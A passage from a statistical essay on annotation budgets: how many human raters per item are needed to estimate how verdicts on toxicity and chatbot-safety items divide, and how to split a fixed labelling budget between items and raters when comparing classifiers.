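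A low KL divergence can allow a large error. If the true split is 60–40 and a sample of 20 raters divides evenly, the sample is wrong by 10 points, a typical error for that number of raters, and shows no majority. Yet the KL divergence is only .020, which would be barely visible on a graph that starts with samples of a few people.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly concludes that 20 raters per item are enough for reasonably reliable estimates of polarization, since adding more improves the estimates only marginally. But the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so improvement always slows as raters are added. On a 60–40 item, going from 5 raters to 20 lowers the standard error from .22 to .11, and the next 20 raters lower it only to .08. The evaluator still has to decide whether an error of .11 is acceptable. The paper also found that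 some variation remained even with very large panels, which it attributes to noise in the data.

How soon the curve flattens also depends on the measure. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on ChaosNLI splits from panels of 3 to 100 raters, then compared their predictions with the full splits of new items. One measure was KL divergence, and the other was whether the models were less certain about the items that divided people more. Models trained on 100-rater splits did better than models trained on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each panel size achieved.

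| Raters per training item | Closeness to the true splits (KL divergence) | Identifying which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mainly on the most popular label's share, which a few raters can estimate fairly well, while identifying contested items also depends on the shares of the less popular labels. The same pattern appeared in an exploratory test on chatbot safety ratings. With three raters, the models achieved 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in identifying contested items.

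These percentages measure the quality of a trained model and are too optimistic as a guide to measuring a single item. A model learns from more than 2,000 items, so many of the errors in individual splits cancel out. The study's direct comparisons of small panels with all 100 raters are a better guide. With three raters, the correlation between an item's apparent and actual level of disagreement was only .44. It rose to .74 with ten raters and .85 with 20. The average error in the less popular labels' shares fell from .097 with five raters to .068 with ten, a factor of 1.43, which is close to the 1.41 that the square-root rule predicts.

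Ten raters per item may be plenty for training a model to predict how verdicts split, but the estimated split on a contested test item still has a standard error of .15.

Peterson and colleagues collected between 47 and 63 judgments for each CIFAR-10H photograph. If 90% of people agree on what a photograph shows, 51 judgments give a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, which is enough to separate clear pictures from ambiguous ones. Estimates for rare answers are less reliable, because a label that 2% of people would choose is absent from 36% of panels this size.

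DICES-350 has more raters, 123 for every conversation, which gives a margin of about ±9 points on a 60–40 item. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the data, leaves the ideal number of raters to future work. All 123 people rated all 350 conversations, so the errors on different conversations are related. If the panel includes too many strict raters, the "unsafe" share will be too high on almost every conversation, and averaging over more conversations won't correct this. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this dependence also makes comparisons between models look more certain than they are.

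Datasets of the usual size cannot answer these questions. To simulate realistic ratings, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, had to assume the shape of each item's distribution, because none of their datasets had enough ratings per item to show it.

### Spearman–Brown and the ranking of items

Researchers who average ratings often choose K with the Spearman–Brown formula. It starts from the single-rater reliability ρ₁, the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same items. The average of k raters then has reliability

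ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

Reliability is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of k raters. A reliability of 1 means that both panels would put the items in the same order with the same relative distances between them.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used the formula to choose the number of raters for drawings by language models. Crowd workers scored each drawing's creativity from 1 to 5, and the researchers wanted a reliability of at least .75, which requires k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ raters, rounded up. A pilot with 30 drawings put ρ₁ at .33, which would require seven raters. Because an estimate from a pilot of that size is imprecise, they instead used the lower confidence limit of .21, which requires 12.

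Their caution paid off. The 12-rater averages in the full study had a reliability of .80, which implies a single-rater reliability of about .25. Seven raters would have reached only about .70. (The pilot and the final study used slightly different versions of the reliability coefficient, so the comparison is approximate.)

A reliable ranking doesn't mean that each item's split is accurate, because reliability measures the raters' error relative to the differences between items. If the items are very different, even a large error rarely changes their order. The table compares two sets of comments.

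| Share of people who call each comment toxic | Raters | Reliability | Standard error for each comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for half of the comments, 10% for the rest | 5 | .90 | .13 |
| 60% for half of the comments, 40% for the rest | 92 | .79 | .05 |

Five raters almost always rank a comment with a true share of 90% above one with a true share of 10%, but they can't show whether the first comment's true share is 90% or 70%. In the second set, 92 raters estimate each comment's share much more accurately, but the reliability is lower because the shares differ so little from comment to comment.

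An average can also completely hide how raters divide. A drawing that everyone scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5. PainterBench also adjusted the scores for differences in how raters used the scale. That makes sense for ranking drawings, but on a toxicity task it could remove real disagreement about how bad a comment must be to count as toxic. Spearman–Brown is the right tool for ranking items by average score, but estimating how people divide requires the standard error of the share of raters giving each verdict.

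### Using a shared prior

Using 92 raters per item is usually too expensive, so evaluators have looked for better ways to estimate how verdicts divide from small panels. One way is to use the other items as evidence, as the Dirichlet prior in the BEST estimator does by adding the same imaginary votes to every item.

If the prior is correct, it reduces error as much as S extra raters per item would, where S is the total number of imaginary votes. The average squared error of a label's estimated share falls from v/K to v/(K + S), where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. With α = (2, 2), S is 4, so five raters with the prior do as well on average as nine without it. When people nearly agree on most items, S may be less than 1, so the prior helps very little.

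The prior improves estimates on average, but it makes them worse for unusual items because it pulls every estimate towards the typical item. In the earlier example, combining five unanimous votes with this prior gave an estimate of 78%. If everyone does think that comment is toxic, the raw votes gave the correct figure of 100% and the prior introduced an error of 22 percentage points.

Kohli tested a simple version that added a third of a vote to each of the three labels. With ten raters per training item, the trained model came almost as close to the true splits as one trained on 100 raters. It did not get significantly better at identifying contested items, which makes sense because adding the same votes to every item provides no information about which ones divide people.

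*Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) describes a more specific prior. It sorts items and raters into clusters and assumes that an item's split depends only on its cluster. Many labels then contribute to each estimate, but a comment that offends people for an unusual reason gets the same estimated split as the rest of its cluster.

### Adding raters where votes are close

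Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to collect fewer for obvious items. Lalor and colleagues suggest, as future work, identifying the examples that need more labels. Homan and colleagues cite an earlier system by Welinder and Perona that selects the most informative labels to collect.

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 labels for the hundred-item test. Ten raters per item would give a standard error of .15 on the contested half. The evaluator could instead have three raters label every item, then spend the remaining 700 labels on the items where they disagree. On average, the three raters would disagree on 36 of the 50 contested items. Each of those would get about 19 more raters, which would reduce its standard error to about .10. The other 14 contested items would get three identical verdicts and no further labels.

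This kind of rule also biases the average, as we saw earlier. It exaggerates agreement even more if collection stops as soon as one side has a set lead. If raters vote on a 60–40 item until one label leads by two, the panel averages about four people and the winning label gets an average of 85% of the votes. In a fixed panel of four, the larger side averages 70%. The share is higher under the stopping rule because collection ends just when the vote looks most decisive.

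To avoid this, an evaluator can use the first three votes only to decide which items get more raters, and estimate the splits from the later votes. Some apparently unanimous items must also get more raters, or the 14 hidden disagreements will be missed. The evaluator could send a random fifth of the apparently unanimous items to a larger panel and count each of these five times when averaging over the test set. This uses up some of the labels the method saved, but the averages are then unbiased.

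### Asking raters for probabilities

Raters could also give a probability instead of a label. Kohli points to work by Collins, Bhatt and Weller on collecting such answers from each rater. Whether this reduces the number of raters needed depends on why people disagree.

Suppose each rater has some probability q of calling a comment toxic, and the average of q over all raters is .6. The variance of a single label has two parts:

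.6 × .4 = variance of q between raters + average of q(1 − q).

The first part comes from differences between people and the second from each person's own uncertainty. If raters report q accurately, the second part disappears. When q varies around .6 with a standard deviation of .2, this reduces the variance from .24 to .04, and a margin of ±10 points takes about 15 raters instead of 92. But when 60% of people are certain that the comment is toxic and 40% are certain that it isn't, everyone's q is 1 or 0, so the second part is already zero and asking for probabilities doesn't reduce the number of raters needed.

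This assumes that people can put accurate numbers on their own uncertainty. Someone who says "70%" may mean little more than "probably". An evaluator could instead ask each rater what share of other people would call the comment toxic. The answers would be more direct estimates of the verdict split, but if most raters misjudge public opinion in the same direction, adding more raters will not correct the error.

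### Sampled labels are not extra raters

The deconvolution draws ten labels per item from the estimated split so that ordinary metrics can be computed from them. These labels contain no information beyond the original votes and the estimate of f, so they are not equivalent to the judgments of ten people.

If five raters label an item that divides raters 60–40, the share giving one verdict has a standard error of .22, ignoring the correction for inconsistency. Drawing ten labels from their observed split adds random variation and raises the standard error to .26. An evaluator who treated those labels as coming from ten real raters would calculate .15. Drawing thousands of labels would remove the added variation, but the standard error would fall only to .22 because the draws reproduce any sampling error in the original five labels. Evaluators should therefore always calculate the margin of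 error from the number of people who labeled the item.

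## Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters when comparing classifiers

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 comments, ten for each of 100, or a hundred for each of ten. The total, N × K, is the same, but the designs differ in how well they show that one classifier is better than another. Several simulation studies found that many raters per item work better, at least for some metrics, while a study of real translation systems found that one rater per item works better. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies score the systems.

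### When one rater per item is best

In the hundred-item test, classifier A matched every majority label and had an individual agreement of 80%. Classifier B went against the majority on 10 of the 50 split items and had an individual agreement of 78%. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect this two-point difference on a larger test with the same proportions.

If A and B give an item different outputs, each label counts as +1 when the rater agrees with A and −1 when the rater agrees with B. If the outputs are the same, the label counts as 0. The average of these values is A's lead. It has two sources of random error: A's lead varies from item to item (variance σ_b²), and raters of the same item disagree (average variance σ_w²). If different people label every item,

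standard error = √(σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)).

The budget fixes NK, so the second term is the same for every design. More raters per item means fewer items, which makes the first term larger. One rater per item therefore always gives the smallest error for an average like this. With 1,000 labels, the standard error in our example is 1.0 points with one rater per item, 1.1 with ten and 2.1 with a hundred. Using ten raters increases the error only slightly here because raters disagree far more than the items differ.

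This assumes items are free. If each item costs as much as c labels, the best number of raters per item is about √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²). In the example, the best number is five when an item costs as much as one label, and ten when it costs as much as four. Comments are cheap to collect, but long chatbot conversations might not be.

Language models that answer differently each time raise a similar problem. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers reduces the noise in a model's predictions but not the variation between questions. Comparing two models on the same questions can cancel much of that variation if the same questions are difficult for both.

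### Simulating a comparison with a known winner

The formula doesn't cover metrics that first combine an item's labels into a mean, a majority or a split. For these, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, developed a simulation in which they know which model is better:

1. For each item, draw a mean rating and a spread. The main experiments used uniform distributions for both. A second set used distributions fitted to the Stanford toxicity dataset, in which five people rated each of 107,620 comments.
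2. Draw K human ratings from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. Draw K outputs for model A from the same distribution. A is the ideal model, because its outputs look just like ratings from another K people.
4. Draw K outputs for model B after shifting the item's mean by a random amount between −ε and ε. The number ε is the perturbation, and a larger value makes B worse.
5. Score both models against the human ratings and take the difference.
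6. Mix A's and B's outputs for each item, draw new outputs for both models from the mixture, and take the difference again. The models are now equally good, so any difference is due to chance.
7. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the average probability that chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the one between the real A and B.

A is better by construction, so a good design should give a p-value near zero. With 1,000 items, a perturbation of .05 and mean absolute error as the metric, the p-value was about .35 with one rating per item and .07 with five. The five-rating design uses five times as many labels, so this comparison doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget.

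People would agree more often with a majority oracle, which always gives the most popular label, than with the ideal model, A. On an item that splits 60 to 40, the oracle would match a random rater 60% of the time. A would match only 52% of the time, because it gives the popular label only 60% of the time. The simulation also draws K outputs from each model, whereas an ordinary classifier gives the same output every time. Both the choice of ideal model and the repeated draws affect which value of K looks best.

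### Numerical ratings

Homan and colleagues fitted this simulation to seven datasets and used it to vary N and K. They mainly used three metrics. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean output for an item and the mean human rating. "Wins" is the share of items on which A's mean is closer to the mean human rating than B's. Earth mover's distance compares the full distributions of outputs and ratings.

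The table shows the smallest budget at which mean absolute error gave a p-value below .05.

| Dataset | Labels needed, perturbation .2 | Perturbation .1 | Perturbation .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech comments | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Stanford toxicity comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
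| MultiDomain (offensive tweets) | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 4,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech about Brexit) | 10,000 | 100,000 | Not reached |

Halving the perturbation usually multiplied the budget by four to ten. At a perturbation of .1, the best K was 100 for every dataset except Measuring Hate Speech, where it was 10. Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics, and that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item for mean absolute error to become significant. ArMIS has 964 tweets with three labels each, fewer than 3,000 labels in total.

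Mean absolute error needs many raters per item because random error in an item's mean rating makes even a perfect model look wrong. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 60% of the time, and model B 50% of the time.

| Raters, and outputs per model | A's average error | B's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .24 | .26 |
| 100 | .06 | .10 |

With five raters per comment, sampling error almost hides the difference between the models. Adding more comments with five raters each makes the two averages more precise, but they stay close together. With 100 raters per comment, the difference is about three times as large and the errors also vary less. In this example, that more than makes up for having a twentieth as many comments.

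The finding that five to ten responses per item are too few depends on how noisy the ratings are and how different the models are. In the uniform simulations by Wein and colleagues, 1,000 items with five ratings each were more than enough at a perturbation of .1, with a p-value of .000002. The results of Homan and colleagues only partly support their claim that counting wins works better with more items and fewer responses. At a perturbation of .1, counting wins needed the smallest budget with 100 responses per item on six of the seven datasets. At .2, it needed the smallest budget with 50 or fewer responses per item on all seven.

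### Categorical labels

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) adapted the simulation to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They fitted a Dirichlet distribution, the type that BEST uses, to real data and drew each item's verdict split from it. Model A draws its outputs from this split, while Model B draws from a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the true split and ε on a random one.

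The next table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value below .05 at a perturbation of .3, with the best K in brackets. Accuracy compares the most common output with the most common human label.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2 | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| DICES-350, chatbot safety | 3 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
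| D3code, offensiveness | 2 | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

On every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 labels. Pandita and colleagues add that the smallest budgets almost always had more than ten raters per item. That is true of total variation distance, but accuracy did best with one or two raters per item on four of the five datasets.

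When the metric is accuracy, using few raters per item works better here because a majority vote can hide B's errors. On a comment that splits raters 90 to 10, model B gives the popular label about 78% of the time on average. With one output per model and one rater, A matches the rater 82% of the time and B about 72%. With 100 outputs per model and 100 raters, the most common output of both models is almost always the popular label, so they have nearly the same accuracy on this comment. This would not happen with two deterministic classifiers, because drawing more outputs would not change their answers.

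The small budgets for total variation distance are less practical than they look because they cover so few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments. In the last row of the table, 250 labels cover a single tweet. One tweet can be enough in this simulation because the fitted distribution makes all tweets almost identical, which no real test could rely on. The distribution's α values add up to about 13,400, so the most common label's share varies by only about 0.4 percentage points from tweet to tweet.

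The best number of raters per item (K) also depends on the statistical method. For total variation distance on the toxicity data, the narrowest 95% confidence interval from 1,000 labels came with five raters per item. The interval was .067 wide and the difference between the models was .063, so an interval centered on that difference would exclude zero. This suggests that 200 comments with five raters each could also separate the models, and they would be a much safer sample than eight comments.

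### Raters who label many items

These simulations treat all labels as independent, as if a different person gave each one. In practice, the same people label many items. Pandita and colleagues examined the consequences in a May 2026 study by resampling the labels in real datasets instead of fitting distributions. Model A's outputs came from resampled raters, and model B's came from the same process with a fraction ε of the outputs changed at random.

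All 123 raters in DICES-350 labeled every conversation, so the researchers could resample whole raters and keep each person's labels together. The toxicity raters worked in groups, with everyone in a group labeling the same 20 comments, so the researchers resampled groups, then the comments and raters within them. For comparison, they also picked raters separately for each item, without tracking which labels came from the same person. They used only this simpler method on D3code.

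| Dataset | How raters were resampled | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Separately for each item | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 40) |
| DICES-350 | Across all items | 5,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Stanford toxicity | Separately for each item | 500 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 9) |
| Stanford toxicity | In batches | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 20) |
| D3code | Separately for each item | 10,000 (K = 100) | 1,000 (K = 100) |

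(The perturbation is .3, and mean absolute error here compares the distributions of labels.)

On DICES-350, keeping each rater's labels together did not change the budget needed for accuracy to reach significance, but it raised the p-value at 5,000 labels from .019 to .045. At a perturbation of .2, accuracy no longer reached significance with any budget up to 50,000, whereas with the simpler method it did so at 25,000. On the toxicity data, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The study tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

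Ignoring shared raters makes the p-values too small because, as we saw earlier, labeling more items doesn't correct for a panel that is too strict. Suppose the share of conversations that a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from person to person. If the same 40 people label 125 conversations, chance differences in their strictness give the overall "unsafe" rate a standard error of

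.10/√40 = 1.6 percentage points.

If an evaluator treats the 5,000 labels as coming from 5,000 people, the calculation gives .10/√5,000, or 0.14 points. This understates how large a difference chance could produce, so the evaluator finds significance too easily.

When two classifiers are scored against the same raters, some of this error cancels. A strict rater lowers the scores of two equally lenient classifiers by a similar amount. But if one classifier removes more comments than the other, strict raters will tend to agree with it more often, and a panel with too many strict raters will favor it on item after item.

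The exact budgets depend on how the labels are simulated. In *Forest vs Tree*, accuracy on DICES-350 required 1,000 labels with one rater per item. In the later study, it required 5,000 labels with 40 raters per item, even when the simulation ignored who the raters were. The simulation method therefore changed the result more than tracking the raters did. The later study also tested only multiples of 20 above K = 10 and stopped at K = 100, so a best K of 100 may mean that an even larger panel would do better. Each toxicity comment has only five raters, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times and can't show what 15 more people would have said.

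### Real translation systems

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared single and double ratings using real systems instead of an artificially damaged model. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and a formula converted the errors into scores. There were 15 sets of translations into German and 13 into Chinese, and three people rated each translation.

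The researchers repeatedly sampled these ratings to create pairs of smaller studies with the same design. Two studies agreed if every system that was significantly better than another in the first study also ranked above it in the second. The stable ranking probability is the share of study pairs that agreed.

For a fixed number of ratings, rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend one rating per item. They explain that the choice depends on whether raters or documents add more noise, and warn that other tasks may differ. They had only three ratings per item, all from experts, so they could not test large panels.

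They also found that the same person should rate every system's translation of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely, because a harsh rater then affects all the systems. Classifier tests have this advantage automatically, since one human label can score any number of classifiers.

### Why the studies disagree

The translation study ranks systems by their average score, so the formula at the start of this section applies, and extra raters only leave less money for new documents. Individual agreement is also an average over labels. But mean absolute error and total variation distance measure the distance from a panel's estimated split, so larger panels help.

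An evaluator who wants to compare predicted splits can often avoid large panels by using cross-entropy, which averages over individual labels. KL divergence gives the same difference between two models' scores, because it only subtracts the entropy of the raters' labels, which is the same for both models. In *Forest vs Tree*, KL divergence worked best with between 100 and 500 raters on four of the five datasets, but the simulation also estimated each model's probabilities from K outputs. Classifiers that report their probabilities don't need that estimate, so one rater per item is enough for an unbiased comparison.

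The studies also cover different ranges of K. At a perturbation of .1, Pandita and colleagues found that the p-value for total variation distance rose sharply until K reached 10, then began to fall. A comparison of one rater with two could therefore favor one even if a hundred would be better than either. Riley and colleagues' result is good evidence about small panels on their task, but large panels could still be better on a different metric.

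The tasks matter too. Translations of different documents may vary greatly in quality, and trained translators mark errors under detailed guidelines. But crowd workers often disagree about whether a chatbot conversation is safe, so a single label is noisier. For an average score, this noise doesn't change the best number of raters per item (K), but it makes extra raters less wasteful. It is a serious problem for metrics that need to know how raters split on each item.

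The most important reason for doubt is that simulated model B, unlike real classifiers, makes random errors that can occur on any item, so a few items with many raters are enough to reveal them. A real classifier might handle most comments well but misread sarcasm. If 5% of comments are sarcastic, a test of ten comments has a 60% chance of containing none, and a thousand raters per comment would not help. Homan and colleagues say that their simulator is not meant to capture the complexity of real model predictions, and *Forest vs Tree* does not validate its results on newly collected data. The simulations show how different metrics respond to rater noise, but an evaluator should not plan a real test around their smallest budgets.

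### Dividing 5,000 labels

Suppose a platform wants to choose between two toxicity classifiers, A and B, based on whose decisions more people would agree with. It can afford 5,000 labels. A pilot suggests that the classifiers make different decisions on 10% of comments. On half of those, 80% of people side with A, and on the other half, 40% do. A's individual agreement is then two percentage points higher than B's.

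If the platform labels randomly chosen comments and every label comes from a different person, the formula gives these results.

| Raters per comment | Comments | Standard error of A's lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.45 points | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.60 points | 3.4 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.74 points | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 points | 1.0 |

A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. One rater per comment is clearly best. With a hundred raters per comment, the difference between the classifiers would probably not reach significance.

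When both classifiers make the same decision, a label can't show which of them people prefer, so nine in ten of the platform's labels contribute nothing to the comparison. The platform could instead run both classifiers on 40,000 unlabeled comments, find the roughly 4,000 on which they differ, and collect one label for each. It would then multiply A's lead on these comments by 0.1, the share of comments on which the classifiers differ, to get A's overall lead. The standard error would fall to 0.16 points if the labels came from different people.

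The remaining 1,000 labels should go to randomly chosen comments, again one per comment, because the 4,000 disputed comments don't show how often people agree with either classifier overall. The random sample estimates each classifier's individual agreement to within about 2.5 points.

Finally, the platform has to decide how many people to recruit. Stricter people will tend to side with the stricter classifier, so the share of disputed comments on which a person sides with A will vary from person to person. Suppose it averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If 500 people label ten comments each, eight disputed and two random, the standard error of A's lead is about 0.20 points. If 50 people label a hundred each, for the same total of 5,000 labels, it is about 0.45 points.
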